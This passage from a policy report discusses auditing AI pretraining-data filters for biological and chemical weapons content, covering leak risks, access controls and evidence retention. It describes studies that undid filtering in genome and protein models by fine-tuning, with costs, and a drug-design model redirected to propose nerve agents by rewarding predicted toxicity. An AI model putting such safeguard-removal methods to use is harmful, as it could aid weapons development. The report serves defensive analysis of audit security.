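Lewis and colleagues give examples of both openness and secrecy going wrong. American officials' concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme, a clear attention hazard. Secrecy went wrong in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence, which kept it from terrorists but also from most of the laboratories that might have developed a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, their results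 contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. An audit could go wrong in the same way if only one virologist may read a page, because nobody else could notice if that virologist wrongly judged it dangerous.

### What each part of an audit could give away

The set of documents removed by filtering is mainly a data hazard. If the steps towards a weapon are spread over a dozen web pages, the set may contain all twelve, which makes each page more dangerous than it would be alone. But a thief would have to sort through the harmless documents in the set, and a document's presence there is only weak evidence of how an expert would judge it. A leak would be worse if the developer had bought or commissioned some of the text, since that material might never have been public.

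The filter specification shows what its makers consider sensitive. A long list of technical terms is a weak attention hazard, because most of the terms are in textbooks. The labelled examples are a stronger hazard if experts chose them. The filter's threshold reveals almost nothing by itself. Anyone who has the specification can also write a dangerous page that avoids the listed words and put it online for the next model to learn from.

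A list of the pages the filter missed is the clearest attention hazard, because it saves an attacker most of the search that Bostrom describes. Because the developer trained the model on these pages, an attacker can also use the list to tell which dangerous questions the model is most likely to answer well. This remains true even if every page on the list later disappears from the web.

Auditors' notes are usually less organised than the list but may contain information that is not public. If a chemist writes in the margin that a procedure fails and explains why, the note is more useful to an attacker than the procedure.

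The audit report can create any of these hazards, depending on how detailed it is. Even a report that names no documents might state that the filter worked well for biology and badly for chemistry, and readers would then know to ask the model about chemistry. The developer needs to know this, but few other people do. In an Effective Altruism Forum post about sharing biological information, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish note that telling one key researcher about an idea sometimes achieves almost all the benefit while avoiding most of the risk. For a list of documents the filter missed, that researcher would be whoever maintains the developer's filter.

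### Would a leaked removed set be a ready-made training set?

If the removed data leaked, an attacker might not have to search for data to undo the filter. The closest tests of this use models that process genetic sequences instead of ordinary text.

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that predicts DNA one letter at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. They hoped this would stop the model from helping anyone design a dangerous virus. Two teams then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the missing data.

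For *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues collected 122 genomes of viruses that harm people. They fine-tuned a genome language model on 110 of them and kept 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They do not state the cost, but 110 genomes is a tiny dataset for AI training.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) used more data. The team fine-tuned a model on 17,055 examples from one group of common human viruses, or 2,618 from another, leaving one species out of each group. After 50 training steps, which took 0.72 processor-hours, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had originally trained on. That much processor time costs about $3 at a rental price of $4 per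 hour.

Recovery was much harder when a whole genus, the next larger grouping, was left out. For one family of viruses, 1,000 steps reduced the model's perplexity (a measure of how uncertain its predictions are) by about 20%, which was still higher than its perplexity on harmless DNA. For another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker therefore needs data on fairly close relatives of the virus, which a removed set would contain.

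Predicting a sequence is a long way from knowing what a virus does, so both teams also tested more practical abilities.

| Ability | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting 12 unseen viral genomes (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 for the copy trained on bacterial viruses | Black and colleagues |
| Recognising Covid mutations that evade antibodies (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | About 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 for a specialist tool | Black and colleagues |
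| Ranking the effects of mutations in human viruses (correlation) | 0.034 | 0.164 | Similar for a protein model trained without such a filter | Wei and colleagues |

These recoveries are modest. A model guessing at random among DNA's four letters would have a perplexity of 4, and 3.55 is still close to that. On the 110 genomes it had trained on, the model's perplexity was 2.16, which suggests that it mostly memorised them. With only 12 test genomes, Black and colleagues could not show a statistically significant advantage over the control. The Covid result is more interesting because none of the three versions had trained on that virus, and only the one fine-tuned on harmful viruses beat chance. But an attacker who wanted this ability would do better with the specialist tool.

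Improving the ranking of mutations took 2,000 steps and 28.9 processor-hours, or about $116 at the same price. In a plain-language summary, Wei, Siegel and Henderson's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes correlations of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable malicious use. Neither team tested whether the fine-tuned model could design a working virus, the ability that most worried Evo 2's developers.

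Some of Evo 2's abilities had survived the filter. Wei and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that make predictions from a model's internal activity, on laboratory measurements without changing the model. Before any fine-tuning, a probe ranked mutations about as well (0.159) as the fine-tuned model did. Another probe, trained on only 37 influenza strains, predicted how deadly other strains are to mice, with a correlation of 0.46. The same method reached about 0.26 using a text model never trained on DNA, so some of the 0.46 probably comes from simple patterns in the strains rather than anything Evo 2 had learned about viruses.

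The probes depended more on laboratory measurements than on the excluded genomes. This fits the argument of *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) that the most worrying data link a virus's sequence to what it does, such as how easily it spreads. Its proposal would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted and puts plain viral sequences near the bottom of its scale. According to the paper, some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and the scale would need revising if this became common. If the argument is right, an audit team makes a collection more dangerous by adding labels, which is how it spends much of its time.

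Evo 2 has no unfiltered counterpart, so neither experiment could measure how much ability the filter had removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved this by training matched models from scratch, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on proteins from the removed families. None of these experiments comes closer to simulating a leak of the removed data.

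Fine-tuning recovered lost ability at every model size. In both tests that the team repeated afterward, the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered ones on average. Recovery cost the most for the largest model, at between $47 and $79 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. For some viruses there was little ability to recover, because most of the loss concerned a single family, the retroviruses.

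The genetic sequences that filtering removes could be used directly as a training set. But leaking them would hardly matter, because they are already in public databases, sorted by species. Maiwald and colleagues therefore leave the cost of finding the data out of their estimate, but warn that it may not be negligible for other kinds of data.

With text, a leak would save an attacker more work, but the set would be less ready to use. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered language models with more fine-tuning than any earlier study they knew of had tried. Maiwald and colleagues price one such run at about $50 if the attacker already has the data, although it did not fully undo the filter. The attack also used a clean collection of scientific papers, whereas a removed set is full of irrelevant pages. A rough calculation gives the cost of training on everything that the strong filter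 in *Deep Ignorance* removed from the main stage of pretraining, assuming 1,000 tokens per document:

- 34.5 million documents × 1,000 tokens = 34.5 billion tokens
- 34.5 billion / 305 million ≈ 113 times as much text as the original attack used
- 113 × $50 ≈ $5,700

A serious attacker could afford that, and sorting the documents first would reduce the cost. None of these experiments tested whether training on such a messy collection works. It probably would to some extent, because the removed documents are by definition the ones the filtered model was not trained on.

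The attacker also needs some technical skill, but less than before. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, lists help with removing safeguards from open-weight biology models as one way language models add to the risk. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data are public. As the technical work gets easier, finding good data becomes a larger share of the remaining work. An attacker can use leaked data from one company's filter to train any open-weight model, so a leak from a company that never releases its own models could undo another developer's filter.

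### A dangerous list made by people studying misuse

Researchers sometimes create hazardous material while trying to warn about it. In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss conference series on arms control invited a small drug-discovery company to talk about how someone might misuse its technology. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account of the series, describes how the company's team used public data to turn software for finding medicines into software that proposed nerve agents. The software normally penalises molecules it predicts are toxic, and the team simply made it reward them instead.

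In under six hours, an AI model listed tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published an account of the experiment in 2022, and it became a standard example of how easily people could misuse AI in chemistry.

The team made none of the molecules and left operational details out of the published account, although the journal's reviewers could see those details. They also planned to control access to their models. Ekins told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that users could get results through an interface without receiving the model. The company could then limit who used the interface and how many molecules they generated.

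In Bostrom's terms, the researchers withheld the data and published the idea. The idea may have been the more useful part, since anyone with similar software could now produce their own list, even if the original were deleted. But nobody knows whether the list was dangerous. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easy it is to redirect such software but did not establish that the new molecules are toxic. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons, told Scientific American that regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology would readily help people develop weapons.

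An audit could produce a similar list. Auditors may question a model about weapons and keep its answers, or have a model write harmful documents to test a filter, as Anthropic's researchers did. They would then hold a hazardous collection that the developer never had. Unlike the list of molecules, it would probably include experts' judgments of which items are realistic, which would remove most of the doubt about whether it is dangerous.

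The teams that attacked the biology models disagreed about how to treat such material. Wei and colleagues released their code and argued that their study gave attackers nothing new because all the data and software were already public. Black and colleagues removed some details of their method and share their code only on request. Maiwald and colleagues also used public sequences, but they withheld their models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code, and cited Bostrom's paper to explain why. The argument from public data is fair for the sequences but weaker for a tested method of combining them, because the method saves other people time even when everything it uses is public.

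### How likely is a leak?

The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose that each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking the material in a given year, a figure made up for illustration:

- each person keeps the material safe with probability 1 − 0.005 = 0.995
- with 5 people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%
- with 20 people, it is 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

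The risk also accumulates over time. If the same 20 people keep their access for three years, the chance is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%.

Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that leaks are independent, meaning that one person's leak makes another's no more or less likely. This is a strong assumption for colleagues who share a server, a manager and habits, but it does not make the result too low. If 0.5% is right for each person, shared causes concentrate the leaks in fewer years, which leaves more years with no leak. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance of a leak among 20 people is only 0.5%. The chance can never be more than 20 × 0.5% = 10%, so 9.5% is already close to the worst case.

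Leaving out risks that do not depend on team size would be a more serious mistake. Suppose hackers have a 2% chance each year of breaking into the team's server, however many people use it. The total risk is then 4.4% for 5 people and 11.3% for 20. Shrinking the team from 20 to 5 removes about three fifths of the risk, compared with three quarters in the simpler calculation. The 0.5% may also be higher for larger teams, because a team that needs 20 people may choose the last few less carefully than the first.

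The risk also depends on what auditors can access. At four characters per token, the removed set from *Deep Ignorance* would fill roughly 140 gigabytes, which would be difficult to take off-site by accident. A list of the filter's misses fits in an email, and an expert could probably remember the worst entries without trying. The list is therefore easier to leak than the removed set and more useful to an attacker for its size.

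The risk of a leak depends on both its likelihood and how much the material adds to public sources. If someone leaked a set of publicly available web pages that a filter had removed, an attacker would save some computing time and a fairly simple keyword search. A single page of a weapons expert's corrections could do more damage. An audit team might reasonably let 20 people see a random sample of the removed pages but only three see the list of hazardous documents the filter missed.

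### The case for auditing anyway

An audit adds only a little to the existing hazard. Most of the text that filtering removes is on the open web, and an attacker can find it without the developer's removed set. AI models that search the web can now find much of it for them, at least if they don't refuse. Lewis and colleagues note that information can become less hazardous over time as well as more so. A list of interesting public pages becomes less useful to an attacker as searching gets easier.

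This argument is convincing for the removed set, but only partly convincing for the list of misses. A search engine or an AI model can find pages that look relevant, but someone still has to work out which are correct. The list contains that judgement, which an attacker without expertise cannot get from the web.

The developer also has the material before any auditor arrives. If 50 of its employees can see the removed set, the same made-up rate gives a 22.2% chance of a leak each year. Adding five auditors raises it to 24.1%. Employees account for most of the risk at that rate, so an audit that led the developer to cut their number from 50 to 20 would reduce the total risk even after counting the auditors. But if the developer would otherwise have deleted the removed set after training, an auditor who asks it to keep the set is responsible for the whole risk, including the chance that an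 employee leaks it.

The most important consideration is what happens without an audit. If a filter has a serious gap and nobody finds it, the hazardous knowledge may end up in a model that millions of people use. A leaked document has to reach someone who can understand it, whereas a model can explain the same content, answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong. To compare the two risks, suppose that an unaudited filter has a 20% chance of a serious gap, and that an audit would find half of such gaps in time for the developer to fix them:

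- the audit lowers the chance of releasing a model with a serious gap by 10 percentage points
- with 5 auditors and a 2.5% chance of a leak, the audit is worthwhile unless a leak would do more than four times as much harm as the gap
- with 20 auditors and a 9.5% chance, it is worthwhile only if a leak would do no more than about the same harm as the gap

The inputs are guesses, but a small team does much better across a fairly wide range of them. Most leaks from an audit would probably do less harm than a serious filtering gap in a popular model, because most of the leaked material would already be public.

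Auditing the filter is less valuable if the model stays on the company's own servers, because the developer can screen questions and answers and add protection when someone discovers a gap. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so auditing its filter is most valuable before then, preferably before training, when removing a missed document takes almost no effort.

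## What may auditors see, copy and keep?

Auditors can see almost everything they need on someone else's locked-down computer, and they seldom need to copy hazardous text. Deciding what they should keep is harder, because other people can't check an audit unless its evidence is kept, but that evidence can leak.

The nearest working precedent comes from copyright lawsuits. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to show its training data to representatives of authors who were suing it. Futurism reports that this was the first time it had let an outside party look. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) lists the conditions, including a computer with no network connection at the company's San Francisco office, a visitor's log and a ban on copying data into notes. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol*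 (2025), which a judge approved in March 2025, sets more detailed rules for newspapers inspecting data held by Microsoft. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order that went beyond inspection and required a training dataset to be handed over, under a security protocol that the parties had to file under seal.

These rules protect trade secrets, but they cover most of the steps an audit would go through. Some are too loose for weapons material because they were meant for readers like a newspaper's lawyer, who does no harm by remembering a paragraph.

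### Vetting and the agreement

Vetting reduces the risk of letting in someone dishonest or careless. The New York protocol requires little vetting. Microsoft receives each visitor's name at least five business days ahead, and the visitor signs a nondisclosure agreement and shows government photo identification. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a stricter routine, in which METR checks candidates' backgrounds and references before hiring them. Each new employee then receives individual training, which includes mock questioning to practise handling sensitive questions.

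Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose graded checks for people who want to use AI models for biology. Their report comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, and sorts models into four risk levels:

- At level 1, anyone may have the model without checks.
- At level 2, the provider checks an email address or phone number and confirms that the user belongs to a relevant institution or group.
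- At level 3, the provider also confirms the user's identity, for example by video call, and looks for publications or other signs that the user is part of the scientific community.
- At level 4, the user must also show a specific project that needs the model, with evidence such as a grant or a colleague's confirmation.

These are the checks for someone who receives the whole model. A user who only sends queries to a copy on the provider's computers faces the checks for the next level down, because the provider can watch for misuse and cut the user off. By the same reasoning, an auditor who reads documents on the developer's machine needs less vetting than one who takes copies home. But almost any hired auditor would pass even the level 4 checks, since the audit itself counts as the project. Those checks establish who someone is and why they want access, which is weaker evidence of discretion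 than a background check.

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An audit that relied on such tests could exclude good specialists without improving safety. Brundage and colleagues mention security clearances only for the highest of their four levels of audit, which they consider infeasible today.

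Brundage and colleagues want a written agreement to state what auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, and when the company can restrict or withdraw access. Auditors who mishandled material would face contractual liability, professional sanctions and, where appropriate, legal sanctions. Such an agreement deters deliberate leaks and prevents some later disputes. But professional sanctions are weaker for AI auditors than for lawyers. A lawyer who breaks a court's inspection order can lose a licence to practise, and AI auditors have no comparable licence. Contractual liability, on the other hand, may scare off some auditors. A large audit firm can insure itself, but a virologist on loan from a university for three weeks would be unwise to accept unlimited damages.

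### Working in the room

The New York protocol puts the data on a secured laptop in a locked room. Visitors may not bring in phones, cameras, computers or drives. These rules make the text difficult to copy or steal remotely, but they slow the work. The room is open from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, but automated searches can run overnight by arrangement. Visitors who want extra software must supply it seven days ahead and get Microsoft's approval. Reading a sample of 100,000 documents, estimated earlier to take about 800 hours, would take four people about five weeks at 8.5 hours a day.

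An offline room also makes pages harder to judge, because reviewers cannot search the web to see how much a page adds to public knowledge. The protocol provides an unmonitored room nearby with internet access, which suits lawyers. But a chemist who searches for the crucial step of a procedure there reveals to the search company which step is crucial. An offline library of textbooks and papers would be safer, though it could never be complete.

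Brundage and colleagues borrow two further ideas from company mergers, where buyers need to see a rival's secrets before the deal is final. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space for analysing sensitive information. A clean team is a small group that may see the information but stays out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. They also suggest splitting an audit among auditors who each examine a different part. In a filter audit, three biologists might read the biology documents the filter is suspected of missing and give the lead auditor only their ratings, and chemists might do the same for chemistry.

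Dividing the work limits what any one person can leak, but it also means the lead auditor signs an opinion based on documents he or she hasn't read. A page on the border between chemistry and biology may reach neither team, and two pages that are dangerous only in combination may go unnoticed. These drawbacks seem acceptable for the list of misses, which is short and sensitive, but too great for a random sample of the removed set.

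### Devices and logs

Auditors who can't work on site need computers that make it hard to copy the material elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers issue monitored, secured devices. METR manages its own devices. Its staff log in with physical security keys or similar hardware, most services accept only approved devices, and only approved programs will run. Some sensitive files are encrypted so that only authorised machines can open them. METR also gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its answers.

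These measures reduce the damage from a stolen laptop or a hacked account, but running them takes a capable IT department, which a university group may not have. Borrowing the developer's laptops would be cheaper, but the developer could then watch the audit. If it learned which words the auditors searched for, it could clean up only the documents containing those words before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company can neither observe nor influence. The New York protocol offers a useful compromise for on-site inspections by letting Microsoft watch visitors only from outside the room, and only to make sure that they do not record, copy or transmit the data.

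Logs help investigators trace a leak, and people who know about the logs are less likely to cause one. Under the protocol, visitors sign in and out each day. METR sends activity records from most of its systems to a central monitor, which looks for signs of compromised accounts and escalates alerts that nobody resolves within 12 hours.

A log that records every document an expert opened, and for how long, is itself a hazard. Experts probably spend the longest on the dangerous documents, so anyone who stole the log would have a rough version of the list of misses. The log should have the same protection as that list, and preferably be kept by someone who is neither a reader nor the developer.

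### Notes and outputs

Visitors under the New York protocol take notes on a separate computer. They may write down statistics and identify particular files, but they may not copy any training data or encrypt their notes. At the end of each day, they can transfer the notes to a drive while a Microsoft representative supervises. These rules stop visitors from taking the data out a little at a time.

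Permitting auditors to identify files would be a mistake in a weapons audit, because a file name beside the word "dangerous" may be all an attacker needs. Auditors could instead give each document an arbitrary number and leave the key that links numbers to documents in the room. They should also avoid writing down corrections to a dangerous procedure, even when the corrections explain a verdict. A later reviewer would then see the verdict without all of the reasons for it, though ratings on fixed, narrow scales would preserve some of them.

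Lawyers who need an excerpt for a court filing save it in a special folder, along with its exact location. Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object. The two sides must then meet within three business days, and if they still disagree, they can ask the judge to decide. A disputed excerpt can take two working weeks to reach the judge, which is tolerable in a lawsuit that lasts years but slow for an audit before a model's release.

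A developer also shouldn't have the final say over which evidence of its own failure auditors may take off-site. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid escalation and independent mediation for disputes over access, and a mediator could settle disputes over this evidence too. The mediator would need technical advice, because a virologist may see a hazard in an excerpt that looks harmless to a lawyer.

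### Biosecurity Data Levels

Few audits could apply the strictest version of every precaution, and most of the documents would not need it. Bloomfield and colleagues offer the most developed scheme for matching precautions to material. Their Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), numbered 0 to 4, classify data by what an AI model could learn from them. The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so BDL-3 data need not come from a level 3 laboratory.

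| Level | Data covered | Access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals and plants) | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits, risk scores |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses from families likely to cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity | The above, plus hardware keys, watermarks and alerts shared between institutions |
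| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use | The above, inside a trusted research environment, plus decoy records and recognition of users by how they type |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants from families likely to cause human pandemics that are worse in these respects than known natural strains | Screening in advance | The above, plus facial recognition and a full record of the data's origin |

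The access column resembles NTI's graded checks, since both check a user's identity first and then their purpose. The technical controls go much further than NTI's, and some would work poorly in an audit. Recognising people by how they type requires months of observation, longer than most auditors would stay. Decoy records, which raise an alarm when someone opens them, would distort a count of misses unless somebody removed them from the results. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to hide sensitive data throughout a research process.

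The top two levels rely on trusted research environments, locked computing systems where approved users bring their code to the data and only checked results can leave. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way, using OpenSAFELY in England and the SAIL Databank in Wales. Bloomfield and colleagues would add biosecurity checks to stop dangerous sequences or workable laboratory procedures from leaving in the outputs. They would also bar researchers from exporting the parameters of models trained there on high-hazard data. These environments work well for searching and counting, but they offer less protection when an expert has to read a document on screen, because the expert can remember it.

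To run the scheme, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write precise rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities, so researchers would not have to guess what someone might misuse. The scientist leading a project would propose a level before collecting any data. An institutional or regional committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the more worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

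The rules would bind privately funded scientists too, unlike much existing US oversight of biology. Congress would pay for a shared research environment that small laboratories could use. If Congress failed to act, funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could write a first version of the rules. The Board's independence is the best part of the plan. The NIH has often overseen research it also funds, and a developer that controls access to the evidence in its own audit has a similar conflict.

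*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after a conference, researchers endorsed a general call to prevent misuse of such AI systems. They did not necessarily endorse the framework's five levels, so Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* overstates the support when it reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework.

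### Would such controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author who otherwise admires the proposal, points out that BDL-3 or BDL-4 would have covered much early research on the virus, such as studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate this problem and would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

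The post replies that this exemption would be hardest to apply early in an emergency, when it would matter most. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to recognise the emergency during those weeks, possibly before it had met.

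This objection is strong for the upper levels but weaker for the genome itself, which would have been BDL-1 and available to anyone who passed basic checks. A rule that lifted restrictions automatically when a health agency reported a new human outbreak, and left the panel to reimpose them, would answer most of the objection. However, some dangerous data would become public during false alarms, and Axios notes that nobody can recall data once they are on the open web.

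The objection hardly applies to an audit, because locking up an auditor's copy of a public web page doesn't stop doctors or vaccine makers from reading the original.

### Applying the levels to web text

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their scheme for new, unpublished pathogen data, and it is hard to extend to a filter audit. The levels cover only viruses, so they don't apply to bacteria, toxins, chemistry, nuclear weapons or hacking. Yassif, writing for NTI, calls it an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range of biological data. The levels also depend on a scientist knowing what an experiment will produce, but an auditor has to read a web page to learn what it contains.

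The scheme fits the material an audit produces better than the documents it examines, because experts' ratings, corrections and lists of misses are new and unpublished. An audit could keep unsorted documents under something like the BDL-1 controls, with logs and limits on copying, and move a page to stricter storage once an expert flags it. A few hundred or a few thousand pages would then need the stricter storage, instead of millions.

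### Why auditors normally keep their papers

Accountants who audit US public companies must keep their working papers for at least seven years under *AS 1215*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB traces this minimum to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The papers must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the original auditors did, what they found and how they reached their conclusions. The original auditors must also record evidence against their conclusions and disagreements within the team. They have 14 days after releasing a report to assemble the final file, and after that they may add to it but not delete anything.

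These rules do not bind someone who audits an AI developer's filter, but the reasons for them still apply. If two virologists rated a page harmless and the model later helps someone misuse the information on that page, investigators will want to know what the virologists saw. An auditor who destroys everything could also hide careless work.

Long retention is risky, however. Suppose that three people can open the file and that each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any year, the invented rate used earlier for audit teams:

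- over three months, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.995^0.75 ≈ 0.4%
- over seven years, it is 1 − 0.995^21 ≈ 10%

PCAOB rules do not require auditors to keep a copy of everything they inspect, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. For most documents, the auditor need only identify the items or explain how they were chosen. The standard gives the example of a sample that starts with invoice 452 and takes every 40th invoice. For significant contracts, however, the file must contain copies or abstracts. A filter auditor could likewise record the sampling rule, the arbitrary document numbers and the ratings. A second auditor could then draw the same sample from the developer's corpus and judge it afresh, provided the developer had kept the corpus unchanged.

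### What chemical weapons inspectors do

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects factories and military sites under an international treaty, so its inspectors regularly see secrets. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, they may request only the information they need and must remove as little of it as possible. Photographs, plans and other sensitive documents needed only for inspecting one site may stay there "under lock and key". As far as possible, the OPCW stores the information it removes in a form that does not directly identify the site.

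Inspectors also may not record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to the treaty. A filter audit could apply the same rule to copyrighted books in the corpus, which would make developers more willing to let auditors in. Auditors might still remember seeing a famous title, but a lawsuit would need stronger evidence than their memory.

A developer that has volunteered for an audit can withdraw more easily than a state that has joined the treaty, because the state is legally obliged to demonstrate compliance. The developer's auditor may also be a small firm that closes within seven years, whereas a standing organisation keeps the treaty inspectors' records.

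### Three places to keep the evidence

The developer could store the audit file under seal, as inspected factories do. This adds little risk, since the developer already has the corpus and needs the list of misses to fix its filter. But it leaves the evidence with the company it might embarrass, and even an honest company can lose data. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the contents of one of two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers had been searching its training data. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* describes the erasure as accidental and says the lawyers had to redo weeks of work. According to Futurism's *File Error*, they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and although OpenAI recovered most of the data, the folder structure and file names were gone.

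The auditor could encrypt the file before leaving and take the key, so that neither the auditor nor the developer could read the file without the other. If the file later disappeared, the next auditor could draw an adverse inference, as Brundage and colleagues recommend when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would not restore the evidence, so a second sealed copy would still be worth keeping elsewhere.

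The auditor could instead keep only a fingerprint, or hash, of each document, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. Changing one letter of the document changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. The auditor can therefore prove later that a document is the one the experts read.

Fingerprints of individual misses are less secret than they seem, because an attacker with a copy of the public web can calculate a fingerprint for every page and look for matches. For a collection the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, assuming 4 kilobytes per document and a processor that handles 500 megabytes a second:

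- 410 million documents × 4 kilobytes ≈ 1.6 terabytes
- 1.6 terabytes / 500 megabytes a second ≈ 55 minutes

The attacker would need the text exactly as the developer had cleaned it, which is a real obstacle if the developer keeps its cleaning method private. A single fingerprint of the whole encrypted file is safer, because it shows whether anyone has altered the file but reveals nothing about any individual page. A fingerprint can't replace the file, so fingerprints work best alongside sealed storage.

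A government custodian, such as a national laboratory or an AI testing institute, would be more independent than the developer and probably better guarded than the auditor. But it would hold files from several developers, so a single break-in could expose them all. In the United States, a list of misses stored there might also count as information under government control, which officials can classify. The auditor could then lose the right to read its own findings. Storing an encrypted file without giving the government the key might avoid this, though no court seems to have considered the question. Foreign developers would probably refuse to have their files stored with the government even if they were encrypted.

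For most material, the best of these arrangements seems to be that the developer keeps it in sealed storage while the auditor holds the key and one fingerprint. Experts' corrections to dangerous procedures need different handling because they add information that is not on the web. A second panel could check the verdicts that depend on these corrections within weeks, and the auditor could then destroy the corrections and keep the ratings. Later reviewers would lose the chance to find a mistake that both panels had made, but few would need the corrections.

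### After the audit

When the work ends, auditors should return their devices and lose their accounts. METR does this routinely and also reviews periodically who still has access. The New York protocol has visitors remove all their notes from the room each day, but in a weapons audit the notes should stay in the room. A signed promise to destroy copies is worth having, but nobody can prove that no copy remains, so it is better never to let copies out.

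Auditors can't return what they remember. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on disclosing confidential information has no end date. Staff who break the rules face disciplinary measures, and in serious cases the OPCW's head may waive their immunity from prosecution. A private auditor who leaked information would often face a civil claim at most, unless the leak also broke a law on secrecy, exports or weapons.

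Leaks can be small and unintentional. METR's list of easy slips includes putting sensitive names in calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, and betting on public prediction markets about matters staff have inside knowledge of. METR also warns against confirming that it does not have access to something, because a later refusal to answer would then reveal that it does. An auditor who tells colleagues that a certain famous paper was not among the misses makes the same mistake.

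A lifelong duty of silence could be a heavy burden for a working scientist. A virologist who reads a public paper during an audit may want to cite it two years later, and an agreement that covered the paper's text would forbid this for no benefit. The agreement should instead cover the fact that the paper was in the audit and what the experts thought of it. The virologist could then discuss the paper like anyone else, as long as nobody could tell from the discussion that the filter had missed it. Under a comparable rule at METR, staff may comment on AI companies only if public information fully supports what they say.

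## How much can be checked without people reading the material?

The most direct way to check a filter is to read a random sample of what it let through. Suppose an auditor wants to show, with 95% confidence, that misses are rarer than 1 in 100,000 documents. The auditor has to read enough documents that finding no miss would be surprising if the rate were that high:

- at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of reading n documents without a miss is (1 − 0.00001)^n
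- this falls to 5% when n ≈ 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000
- at a minute each, 300,000 documents take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one full-time reader

The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, but the number of misses that could remain grows with it. In a corpus of 100 million documents, a clean sample of 300,000 is still consistent with up to 1,000 misses. The test is also hard to pass. A filter with a true miss rate of 1 in 200,000 is twice as good as the claim requires, but a sample of that size would contain 1.5 misses on average and would have only a 22% chance of containing none. Even at 1 in a million, the filter would fail about a quarter of the time. An auditor can allow for one miss by planning a larger sample from the start, of about 474,000 documents.

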